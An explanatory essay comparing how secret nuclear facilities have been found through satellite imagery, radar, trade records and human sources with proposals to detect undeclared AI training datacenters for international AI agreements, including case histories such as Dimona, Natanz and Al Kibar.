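# Finding secret nuclear facilities and finding AI datacenters: how satellite imagery, trade records and human sources compare

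## What does it mean to find a facility from a distance?

Governments and independent analysts look for hidden nuclear facilities by combining evidence from satellite images, trade records, informants, and dust that carries nuclear material. Governments began photographing one another's territory from orbit around 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, now uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its visits. Academics and non-profit groups buy similar images and publish what they find.

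Several proposals for limiting dangerous AI would borrow the method. The treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt the development of more dangerous systems but allow current, safe uses. It would only work if each country could tell whether another was cheating. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested finding unauthorised datacenters by their appearance and heat, and cited the IAEA's use of imagery as a precedent. Six of the eight such proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU* included satellite surveillance. The Federation of American Scientists, long known for counting nuclear warheads, also published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

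Nuclear restraint has rested largely on watching a few kinds of plant that most people never go near. If dangerous AI also needs a rare kind of building, governments could watch those buildings without monitoring everyone's laptops. Whether that works depends on how much of the nuclear record really came from watching plants, and on whether a large cluster of AI chips is as easy to spot as a reactor. One of the treaty's drafters had doubts about the second point. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advised governments to track the chips themselves "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers".

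### Bomb material and training clusters

A nuclear weapon needs a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making that material is the hard part, so controls focus on the plants that make it. There are two ways to make the material.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. One machine separates very little, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands in series and in parallel. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons designers want about 90%. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade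 as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

The other route uses a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over several days. A reactor of the right type makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so a 25 MW reactor running 300 days a year yields about 7 kilograms, close to the 8 that the IAEA counts as one bomb's worth. The plutonium is in intensely radioactive spent fuel, which a second facility, a reprocessing plant, has to dissolve in acid to separate the plutonium chemically. Each of these plants has its own signature, an observable trace such as a cooling tower or a security fence around a large windowless hall.

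An AI training cluster is a collection of specialised chips wired together to work on one model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, over weeks or months; running the finished model is called inference. The chips are kept close together because they must exchange results constantly during training and longer links cost more. *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an industry analysis by Patel and Nishball (2024), explains that the cheap optical links reach about 50 metres, links that reach up to two kilometres can cost two and a half times as much, and longer ones cost at least ten times as much. It estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days, and that 100,000 of the later H100 chips could have trained it in four days. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis has more than 100,000 H100s, according to notes kept by the supercomputing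 specialist Glenn Lockwood. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, put the computing power of Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026.

The chips are housed together today because it costs less, but that could change. Scher and Thiergart worry most about distributed training, in which many modest datacenters share one training run over longer links. If it becomes practical, the large building will no longer be necessary.

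The simplest measure of a cluster's physical size is the power it draws. Patel and Nishball start with the H100 chip, which draws 700 watts. The rest of the server (ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies) adds about 575 watts per chip, and storage and switching add another 10% or so. That comes to 1.4 kW per chip, or 140 MW for 100,000 chips, which they round up to about 150 MW. Scher and Thiergart, working from Nvidia's data sheet for the server, get about 130 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover everything else, which gives about 1.45 kW per chip, between the other two estimates. A fair working figure is therefore 1.3 to 1.5 kW per H100, or 130 to 150 MW for 100,000 of them, so one megawatt supports roughly 700 chips.

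These numbers describe IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50% according to Epoch AI, so the whole site might need 155 to 225 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten round to 1 kW a chip, so their 10 MW facility with 10,000 chips would need 13 to 15 MW on the figures above. The conversion is also specific to the H100 and less accurate for newer hardware. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by 2028, or 0.44 kW each. A site can therefore hold several times more computing after a few years while drawing the same power.

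### What satellites record

Optical satellites carry cameras that need daylight and a clear sky. What an analyst can learn depends mostly on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at 10 metres, and the images are free. At that resolution a large datacenter fills a few hundred pixels, enough for Epoch AI to date the clearing of land and the arrival of a roof. Epoch AI also estimates a site's capacity by counting the fans on its cooling units, and for that it wants images at 30 centimetres or better. Matt Korda, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, writes in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that around 2010 the best resolution most vendors offered at an affordable price was close to one metre, which shows an aircraft on a runway but not its type. Several companies now sell images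 at 25 centimetres or better.

Sharper images generally cover less ground because the same area takes far more pixels. A million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt, takes 10 billion pixels at 10 metres and 11 trillion at 30 centimetres. Operators of sharp cameras therefore point them where customers ask. Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024), in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, counted about 700 imaging satellites in orbit and noted that some constellations return to a place roughly every 20 minutes. They also warned that daily high-resolution images of many sites, or of a large region, are extremely expensive. Korda writes that some fleets now photograph the whole globe daily at 50 centimetres, but this seems too optimistic, since the best-known daily survey of the Earth's land, by the American company Planet, has a resolution of roughly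 three to four metres.

Radar satellites supply their own illumination, so they work at night and through cloud. In synthetic aperture radar, the satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes, and software combines echoes from many points along the path into one image, as if the antenna were far longer than it is. The image is harder to read than a photograph, but it is very good for showing change. If a satellite repeats the same path, an analyst can compare the two recordings and find ground that was disturbed in between. In Korda's example, an ordinary photograph shows a road leading into a facility, and the radar comparison shows that something disturbed the road between the two dates, possibly construction or heavy vehicles. Europe's Sentinel-1 provides free radar images every week or two, at a resolution of around 20 metres. The commercial radar operator ICEYE claims,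 according to Energy Daily, a resolution of 25 centimetres in its sharpest mode and coverage of up to 60,000 square kilometres per scan in a much coarser one.

Thermal infrared sensors measure the radiation that warm surfaces give off. They work at night but not through thick cloud, and they are the coarsest of the three. The American Landsat satellites record heat at a resolution of about 100 metres every eight days, so a building and its car park can fall in the same pixel. Commercial sensors now record finer detail. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company, released a 3.5-metre thermal image of a bitcoin-mining datacenter in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows the temperature of roofs, cooling units and electrical equipment. An analyst has to infer the activity "inside" the site that SatVu advertises the image as revealing.

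### Searching, identifying and monitoring

Finding a facility can mean three different tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Searching means looking through a whole country for sites that nobody has pointed out. Identifying means working out what a suspicious site is for. Monitoring means checking what has changed at a known site.

Monitoring a known site is the easiest task, and it accounts for many of the publicly known successes of satellite imagery. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to show new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur in western China. That was valuable work, but Lop Nur has been known as China's nuclear test site since the 1960s. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* suggests that countries could check the decommissioning of a datacenter as they once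 checked the decommissioning of weapons. They probably could if they had a list of datacenters. The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow verified cuts to each other's nuclear arsenals, also dealt mainly with known targets, the weapons and bases that each side had declared.

Epoch AI mostly identifies datacenters and then monitors them. It learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. A *New York Times* report, for example, alerted it to Amazon datacenters in Mississippi. Its researchers then looked over Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The catalogue favours large sites, recent ones and the United States,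 so the missing share doesn't measure how often satellites fail to find datacenters. Although the companies mostly publicise what they build, Epoch AI still expects some datacenters to be so obscure that no news, rumour or database mentions them.

Searching does sometimes work. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a short Chinese state-television video of a military exercise to locate a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres. The video was the tip-off, the first information that told analysts where to look. Inflatable domes, like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter, protected some of the new missile silos there from the weather and hid them from satellites. In 2021, within a single month, Korda and others looked for more of the domes across northern China and found three further fields with room for 320 silos. The search area was vast, but almost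 nothing else in that landscape looks like the domes, so the covers meant to hide the silos made them easy to pick out.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most searches don't have such a convenient target. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are secret datacenters, and an analyst runs software over images of all of them. The software flags all ten datacenters, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, or about 1,000. Only ten of the roughly 1,010 flagged buildings are secret datacenters, so each has about a 1% chance of being one.

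In general, if a share *p* of the buildings are targets, the software catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the chance that a flagged building is real is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in 10,000, the share of flags that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate *f*. Raising *s* would barely change it, because the software already catches every target. For half the flags to be real, *f* would have to fall from 1% to 0.01%.

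If checking each flag by eye takes two hours, 1,010 flags take one person about a year, which a large intelligence agency can easily manage. Sites that better images can't settle are a harder problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite images especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites, but no government is going to admit foreign inspectors to a thousand warehouses and hospitals so that they can find ten datacenters. Real countries are also bigger than the example. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, so flagging 1% of them would produce nearly 60,000 flags.

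A 1% error rate isn't pessimistic either, at least for a single feature. Cooling towers are among the better clues to a large datacenter, yet Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have one. They reasonably argue that a whole array of towers beside a much smaller building would be far rarer. Requiring several unusual features at once is the right way to lower *f*. A second test with a 1% error rate would cut the 1,000 false alarms to ten, but only if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. Backup generators, for instance, are a poor second test for cooling equipment, because hospitals have both. Each added test may also miss real targets. If two tests each miss one target in ten, about eight in ten pass both.

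Ordinary datacenters are harder to rule out because they pass every test. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 datacenters worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. An undeclared datacenter, one that its owner should have reported and didn't, can look exactly like a legal one, so a search also needs a reliable list of legal datacenters to exclude.

A tip-off narrows the search, which raises *p*, the chance that any given building is a secret datacenter. Suppose an informant or a customs record places one secret datacenter in a county with 500 large buildings. The same software now produces about five false alarms and one real hit, and one analyst can check all six in a day or two.

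## Which features give away reactors, enrichment plants and test sites?

The most useful clues that a suspicious building could be nuclear are features that the process inside can't do without. By that standard, gaseous diffusion plants, an old and very bulky kind of enrichment plant, are the easiest to recognise, followed by plutonium reactors, then reprocessing plants, then test sites. Centrifuge plants are by far the hardest, and Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have all built them.

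### Diffusion plants, reactors and reprocessing plants

In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, with uranium-235, get through slightly more often. The gain is tiny: at best, one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.0043. Going from natural uranium to 90% means multiplying that ratio by about 1,260, so the gas needs at least

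ln 1,260 / ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,670

passes in a row. Real plants need more, because barriers are imperfect and each stage sends part of its gas back for another try. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, looked at how satellites could help to verify a proposed ban on making bomb material. The American diffusion plant he describes, at Portsmouth in Ohio, had 4,020 stages in three buildings that covered more than a third of a square kilometre. Every stage has a compressor, so an analyst also expects high-voltage lines, a large switchyard and often a power station next door. Even China's much smaller plant at Lanzhou had a hall about 600 metres long. An aluminium smelter has long halls and a huge electricity supply too, but not much else does. Diffusion is now obsolete, however, so a state starting today has little reason to build the plant that satellites would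 find most easily.

A plutonium reactor has to get rid of its heat, using a river or the sea, a large pond, or cooling towers, all of which are visible from above. Zhang studied declassified American spy-satellite photographs of a Chinese plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, in Gansu province, from 1969 and 1972. At a resolution of about 1.8 metres, they show six cooling towers, each roughly 20 metres across at the top. The reactor also had a tall stack, which releases any radioactive gas from damaged fuel high above the ground. The stack and the perimeter fence were too narrow to see, but their shadows were visible, and an analyst who knows the angle of the sun can work out an object's height from the length of its shadow. The site had no coal heaps or oil tanks, which would have suggested a conventional power station, and no high-voltage lines to carry electricity to customers.

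A working cooling tower gives off a plume of vapour that is visible in satellite images with one-metre resolution. Reactor fuel needs at least several weeks of irradiation to build up a useful amount of plutonium, so a satellite that returns every few days should photograph the plume.

Reactors are easier to confuse with other buildings during construction. Pabian's *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (2015) describes a large circular foundation near Shiraz, Iran, that resembled the early stages of the reactor at Arak. The location was also plausible, because Iran had told the IAEA that it would build a research reactor at Shiraz. Photographs that people had posted online showed that the foundation belonged to a 30-storey cylindrical hotel.

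Because spent fuel is highly radioactive, operators of reprocessing plants must work by remote control behind thick concrete. The traditional design therefore puts the chemical steps end to end in one long, narrow building. A 1971 photograph of the Soviet plant at Seversk, in Siberia, shows a building more than 800 metres long. Its very tall stack draws air out and keeps the pressure inside lower than outside, so that air leaks inwards. The process also leaves highly radioactive liquid, which must be stored in tanks or ponds. A large plant also receives frequent deliveries. The American one at Hanford received more than 1,000 rail shipments of spent fuel from a single reactor in a year.

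A plant that separates only enough plutonium for one bomb a year handles relatively little fuel and can pass for an ordinary chemical works. North Korea called its plant at the Yongbyon nuclear centre a radiochemical laboratory. Zhang accepted that satellites would struggle to find very small plants, and he expected no usable heat signature even from large ones. Analysts therefore watch traffic closely. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, reported a cargo truck on the road to the building that receives spent fuel, and nearby digging that it linked to waste storage. One truck is weak evidence that a plant is separating plutonium. Waste buildings can also mislead. *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, by Jasani, Richter and colleagues, reports that IAEA inspectors in the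 early 1990s saw only one floor of a suspected waste building at Yongbyon, which had another floor below ground.

### Test sites

To prepare an underground nuclear test, engineers either dig a tunnel into a mountain, as North Korea did at its Punggye-ri test site, or drill a vertical shaft. They pile the excavated rock outside. They then run cables from the bomb to recording equipment on the surface, because the explosion destroys anything close to it, and plug the hole to keep radioactive gas in. The signs are tunnel mouths, growing spoil heaps, drilling rigs, cable runs and instrument trailers. Mines also have tunnels and spoil heaps, so the cables and instruments are much stronger evidence of a test site, but they may not appear until a test is close.

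Small movements can help analysts interpret activity at a site they already know. Pabian compared two images of Punggye-ri from the spring of 2014, taken 59 minutes apart by different companies' satellites. The earlier image shows two dark cars and two possible escort vehicles at one tunnel entrance. In the later image they are gone, and two dark vehicles are at another entrance about a kilometre away. Pabian's reading of this as an official visit to both tunnels is reasonable, although the second image is too blurred to show that they were the same cars. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* similarly used commercial images to follow developments at several test sites between July 2023 and March 2024.

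Images of unfamiliar sites are easier to misread. A magazine once published an image of what it claimed was the site of India's 1998 nuclear test, but the image showed a livestock pen. Using a test site does reveal it, however, because a nuclear explosion of any size shakes the ground and seismometers record it.

### Why centrifuge plants are the hard case

A centrifuge enriches uranium much more in one pass. If each stage multiplies the isotope ratio by 1.3, a plausible figure for a simple machine, the calculation above gives fewer than 30 stages instead of 1,670. The plant can therefore be small. Simple centrifuges, like the first ones Iran installed, each do roughly one SWU a year, so about 5,000 of them could make enough uranium for one bomb a year in a building the size of a large supermarket.

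A centrifuge enrichment plant needs little power and no cooling towers. Zhang calculated that the thermal satellites available in 2000 could not have detected the slight warmth of its roof. Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* states that enrichment plants have few visible features and are generally hard to tell from other industrial plants by remote sensing alone. An analyst can look for ventilation and cooling units on an otherwise plain hall, and for fences and guard posts around it, though many factories and army depots have some of these features too.

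Satellite images of the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon suggested that it was running, but analysts needed another source to know what the building held. In 2014 a coarse thermal image showed a warm patch at one corner of the plant. Sharper photographs of the same corner showed two banks of three small cooling units, one bank for each of the plant's two halls. A photograph from January 2014 also showed white deposits beside both banks, probably vapour that had frozen as it came out, which suggested that both halls were already running. Analysts knew the building held centrifuges because North Korea had shown the American scientist Siegfried Hecker around it in 2010.

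Buildings without distinctive features are easy to misidentify. Pabian describes a factory at Hasakah in north-eastern Syria that was suspected of being a secret centrifuge plant but was in fact a cotton-spinning mill. The evidence that cleared it included a German journalist's interview with the engineer who had built it. In 2015 an Iranian opposition group claimed that centrifuges were running under a building in Tehran. The researcher Jeffrey Lewis found a GPS track that a European technician had left on a public map after visiting the building. He wrote to the technician and concluded that the building most likely processed identity cards.

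*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) reviewed ways to detect traces of nuclear activity in the environment. It found that nobody had deployed a robust system, partly because of cost, weak detectors and simple countermeasures, and concluded that verification would have to rely on other methods in the long run. Software that searches satellite images has few nuclear sites to learn from. Hoster and colleagues tried to get round this by generating artificial satellite images of a nuclear power plant, with cooling towers, stacks, steam and parked cars. They acknowledge that the images lean towards existing ideas of what such a plant looks like. A program trained on them might be good at finding conventional reactors but fail to recognise a plain hall full of centrifuges.

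### Following one site over time

Since a single image of a centrifuge building reveals little, analysts collect many and look for changes. *Satellite Imagery in the Nuclear Age* (2025), a beginners' guide from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends establishing the context before collecting any images.

Researchers had unusually good context for studying Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a workshop where Iran assembled centrifuges, and that September Iran announced that it was building a replacement inside the nearby mountains. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation followed the work. They used 84 satellite images from May 2018 to May 2021, about one every 13 days, and software that counted the vehicles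 in each.

The images show that construction began between 30 August and 14 September 2020, which fits Iran's announcement. Over the next three months the number of vehicles rose ninefold. It fell again in the spring of 2021, by which time workers had hardened the roads and built a new car park. The researchers concluded that the facility was mostly complete. Allison Puccioni, one of the team, estimated that it might start assembling centrifuges in 18 months to two years.

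The start date is solid because it only requires one image without digging and a later one with it. The estimate of progress was much shakier, because a car park empties for many reasons and the number of cars outside a mountain is only loosely related to how much rock is left to remove inside it. Open Nuclear Network, using data that ran into 2022, still described the excavation as ongoing. After two years of close attention, analysts knew when the digging had begun and where the tunnels went in, but the network left open whether the site was for making centrifuges or for enriching uranium with them.

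### What radar adds

Open Nuclear Network studied the same mountain with radar. A radar satellite records the strength of each echo and its phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. The echo from one pixel combines reflections from thousands of stones, ruts and bits of rubble. If none of them has moved when the satellite returns to the same position, the pattern of phases will be almost identical. A truck driving across shifts them and changes the pattern, even if the ground looks the same in a photograph. Analysts measure the match, called coherence, from 0 to 1 and map where it drops. Korda's disturbed road, in the previous section, was an example.

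Open Nuclear Network compared 43 radar images from one year of a uranium mine in Kazakhstan that has no pit. The operators dissolve the uranium underground and pump the liquid up, so there are no heaps of ore or waste rock. An ordinary image shows some buildings and vehicle tracks, but it is difficult to tell where the mining is going on. The radar comparison shows the disturbed ground clearly.

Phase can also show that the ground has risen or sunk. The pulse travels down and back, so if the ground drops by a millimetre, the path gets two millimetres longer. Sentinel-1 uses waves about 5.5 centimetres long, so a full cycle of phase corresponds to about 2.8 centimetres of movement, and a tenth of a cycle to about three millimetres. Moist air delays the signal and can look like movement of that size, so analysts combine many images to average out its effect.

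Open Nuclear Network studied the mountain at Natanz using 393 satellite images from 2014 to 2022. The ground just above the tunnel entrances was deforming, and the movement sped up in late 2020 and early 2021, soon after digging started. Ordinary photographs can't show this kind of change. The analysts already knew which mountain to examine, so the images confirmed activity at a known site. Finding an unknown site this way would be harder, because landslides, groundwater and mines also move many slopes by a few millimetres.

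Comparing radar coherence between satellite passes works well at Natanz because the site is dry and bare. At sites with leaves, crops or snow, the surface changes naturally between passes, so coherence drops everywhere and a fresh track doesn't stand out.

### Burial and disguise

States that want to hide a nuclear plant from satellites mostly build it underground or disguise it. The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors and a reprocessing plant inside a mountain beside the Yenisei river. China placed many of its later nuclear facilities around the Sichuan basin, where low cloud usually blocks cameras. Radar works through cloud, which removes some of that protection, although wet, vegetated land makes it harder to detect ground changes by comparing the phases of successive radar images.

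Underground plants still need electricity, air and an entrance, so parts of them reach the surface. According to Pabian, Iran tried to hide these parts at the original underground halls at Natanz by burying the utility lines, putting the electrical substation inside a building that looked like a workshop, and covering the vehicle entrance with a false warehouse. The cover story was a project to stop the desert spreading. Iraq had also buried about the last 1.5 kilometres of the high-voltage line to Tarmiya, one of its enrichment sites.

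Even a reactor can be disguised if its builders are determined. Syria sank most of its reactor at Al Kibar below ground level, where the surrounding terrain hid it from view. It gave the part above ground a false exterior to look like one of the Byzantine forts along that stretch of the Euphrates. The reactor also had no cooling towers, which are a good clue when present.

Covers can also attract attention. After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, new roofs appeared over bombed buildings at Iranian nuclear sites. Analysts cited by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB thought they were meant to conceal recovery work. The roofs hid the details but showed that something was going on underneath, as the domes over China's missile silos had.

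Pabian judges that efforts to hide from overhead cameras are rarely completely successful. That may be true, but the evidence is biased toward failed efforts, because nobody can count the sites that are still hidden.

### Could AI help the hiders more?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that methods of hiding nuclear work may soon improve faster than methods of detecting it. Companies improve general-purpose AI models for commercial reasons, and models that get better at science and engineering could also give better advice on centrifuges. Combined with 3D printing, such models might let a state make parts it would otherwise have to import. Detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led the IAEA to seek wider inspection rights. Satellite analysts also use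 AI, such as when counting vehicles at Natanz, but Allison and Herzog expect bureaucracy and small budgets to slow official agencies down.

Allison and Herzog model this by scoring detection and hiding on the same scale. Detection starts at 50 and gains 5 points in year three and 4 more in year seven. Hiding starts at 20 and climbs along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The bigger hiding's lead, the lower the chance that others detect a secret programme, down to a minimum of 10%. In the model, states attempt one about every 20 years. Allison and Herzog then vary how fast hiding improves. One further variation adds a crash programme to improve detection, and another has states try up to four times as often once hiding is well ahead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

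| How fast hiding improves | Basic case | Crash detection programme | More attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (AI progress levels off) | 16% | about 0% | 16% | about 0% |
| Steadily | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Very fast (score doubles every seven months at first) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the bottom row, a crash programme barely helps unless the model also includes extra attempts. This follows almost directly from the starting scores and growth rates. The detection rate in the model changes sharply with detection's lead over hiding, from about 98% of programmes when detection leads by 10 points to about 12% when it trails by 10. The expected number of undetected programmes in the basic case is therefore close to 0.045 for each year after hiding overtakes detection. In the very fast case, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the crash programme delays that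 by only about four months.

Allison and Herzog acknowledge much of this. They call the index a heuristic and say the numbers behind the extra attempts rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". One of their checks also looks wrong. They report that raising the 10% floor to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, but their equations give a fall of about 6%.

The most important assumption is the ceiling of 120, which is meant to represent physical limits but is about twice the level that detection reaches without a crash programme. If the true ceiling were below 50, hiding would never overtake detection, however fast AI improved. A ceiling that low seems closer to the truth for reactors, since good advice doesn't reduce the heat given off in producing a given amount of plutonium. The argument that hiding could overtake detection is stronger for centrifuge plants, which are already small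 and plain, and many states have been held back by a lack of skill in building the centrifuges and keeping them running.

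## Were secret nuclear sites found by satellites or by people?

People usually provided the first clue to a secret nuclear plant and usually settled what it was for. Analysts used satellite images mostly in between, to locate a site, date its construction or follow its progress. The main exceptions are a South African test site and China's new missile silos, which stood in open desert and resembled few other structures.

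The evidence is thin for recent cases, because governments still protect their sources. The fullest record is for Israel's reactor at Dimona.

### Dimona

Israel agreed with France in October 1957 to build a large plutonium reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and began work on the site in early 1958. The United States identified the site as a nuclear reactor in late 1960. The earliest tip in the declassified files came from a businessman. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) reproduces an embassy report of a July 1960 conversation with an employee of American Machine and Foundry, which had supplied Israel with a small research reactor. An Israeli oil executive had told him that French staff were building a reactor near Beersheba. The executive wrongly thought it was a power station, but he was right that the French were involved and that work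 had started about two years earlier.

Officials were slow to follow this up. The report took weeks to reach the government's nuclear specialists, and in October the State Department sent its embassies a list of technical questions marked as routine. In Paris, a member of the French atomic energy commission denied that it was helping Israel to build a power reactor, which was literally true because Dimona wasn't a power reactor. When the American ambassador flew near the site by helicopter that September and someone asked about the construction, his Israeli host made up an answer on the spot, saying it was a textile plant.

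American and British military attachés then photographed the site from the ground, and their pictures showed the reactor's dome. In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, visited Israel to advise on training. His hosts called the site an agricultural experiment station. Gomberg noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed, and someone at a research institute let slip that they expected to handle grams of plutonium. When American officials showed him their photographs, he saw that the site closely resembled France's plutonium reactor at Marcoule. On 8 December 1960 the intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site. Eight days later the French foreign minister admitted to his American counterpart that the reactor was a replica of Marcoule.

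Aerial photographs may have revealed Dimona two years before the businessman's tip. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic centre, said decades later that U-2 spy planes had photographed the excavation in 1958. By his account, analysts judged it a probable nuclear site, and the centre's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower, who did not react. The agencies' review of the failure, finished in January 1961, does not mention the U-2. According to the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed*, a more highly classified review may have existed, so the omission is weak evidence that the U-2 flights did not detect the site.

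The review found that the government already had enough information to recognise the site at least a year earlier. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat. Analysts assumed he meant the small American reactor, and the State Department filed the report under general research instead of nuclear energy. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, but senior officials did not read the memo about it until December 1960. An intelligence source also reported the Negev site in mid-1959, but officials discounted the tip because other claims in the report were demonstrably false.

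A plutonium programme needs a reprocessing plant as well as a reactor, and Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether Dimona had one. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, published an assessment from December 1960 that correctly said Dimona would have one. Every later American assessment they know of treated the question as open until the late 1960s. American inspectors toured Dimona on 30 January 1965 and found no weapons-related activities, according to documents reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. The plant was underground, and the public first saw it in 1986, in photographs that a technician, Mordechai Vanunu, had taken inside.

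### The Kalahari test site

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Brezhnev also wrote to the British prime minister. South Africa had drilled two shafts, each about 230 metres deep, at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert, according to British papers described in History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

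It is less clear how the Soviets found the site. In the usual account, given by Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog about nuclear policy, the satellite Cosmos 922 photographed it on 3 and 4 July, and the Soviets took another look with a second satellite, Cosmos 932, before concluding that South Africa was preparing a test. But Dieter Gerhardt, a South African officer who spied for Moscow, later told the journalist Ronen Bergman that he was the source. According to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*, a satellite found the site first, and a naval officer working for Soviet military intelligence then confirmed the find on the ground.

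The exact dates and the second satellite make the Wilson Center's order of events more plausible, and Gerhardt had an obvious reason to play up his own part. But Moscow also had a reason to credit a satellite, because Gerhardt was still spying in 1977 and South Africa didn't learn of it until the 1980s. Soviet officials' statements from the time therefore can't settle the question.

The American evidence is just as ambiguous. The National Security Archive lists Vastrap among the South African sites that American intelligence focused on, and the British papers suggest that Washington had similar satellite pictures but didn't share them until after Brezhnev's letter. Either American analysts had missed the shafts, which would be a failure of imagery, or they had seen them and kept quiet. South Africa called off the test under diplomatic pressure, but in 1993 it admitted that it had gone on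 to build six bombs.

### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, published commercial satellite images of Natanz that showed enormous halls under construction below ground level, and concluded that they were for centrifuges. IAEA officials visited in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, next to halls meant for more than 50,000.

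Natanz is the standard example of a person finding a site and a satellite confirming it. An Iranian opposition group made Natanz public in August 2002, and satellite images then corrected the group's account of the site's purpose. It's unclear whether the group found Natanz itself. American officials later indicated that they had already been watching the site, and many writers suspect that a foreign intelligence service passed the information to the group. Iran argued that it had broken no rule by staying silent, since its agreement with the IAEA at the time required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

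Fordow is a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran had been building it in secret for years. American officials told reporters that they had followed the site for several years and had waited until several independent sources showed what it was for. Most people who study the case think Iran wrote to the IAEA because it had learned that other governments knew about the site. Satellites could photograph the tunnel entrances and earthworks, but not the inside of the mountain. IAEA inspectors visited that October and confirmed that Iran had designed the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges.

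In April 2008, American officials described how they had found Al Kibar, the disguised Syrian reactor on the Euphrates. After receiving reports of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea, they searched satellite images of the region and in 2006 noticed a large building whose purpose they could not work out. In the spring of 2007 they obtained photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building, which showed a reactor closely resembling North Korea's at Yongbyon. Journalists have since reported that Israeli agents copied the photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007.

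The false walls kept analysts from identifying the building in satellite images for about a year after they had found it. Once they knew what it was, they went back to older images and traced its construction to 2001, before the outer walls hid its shape.

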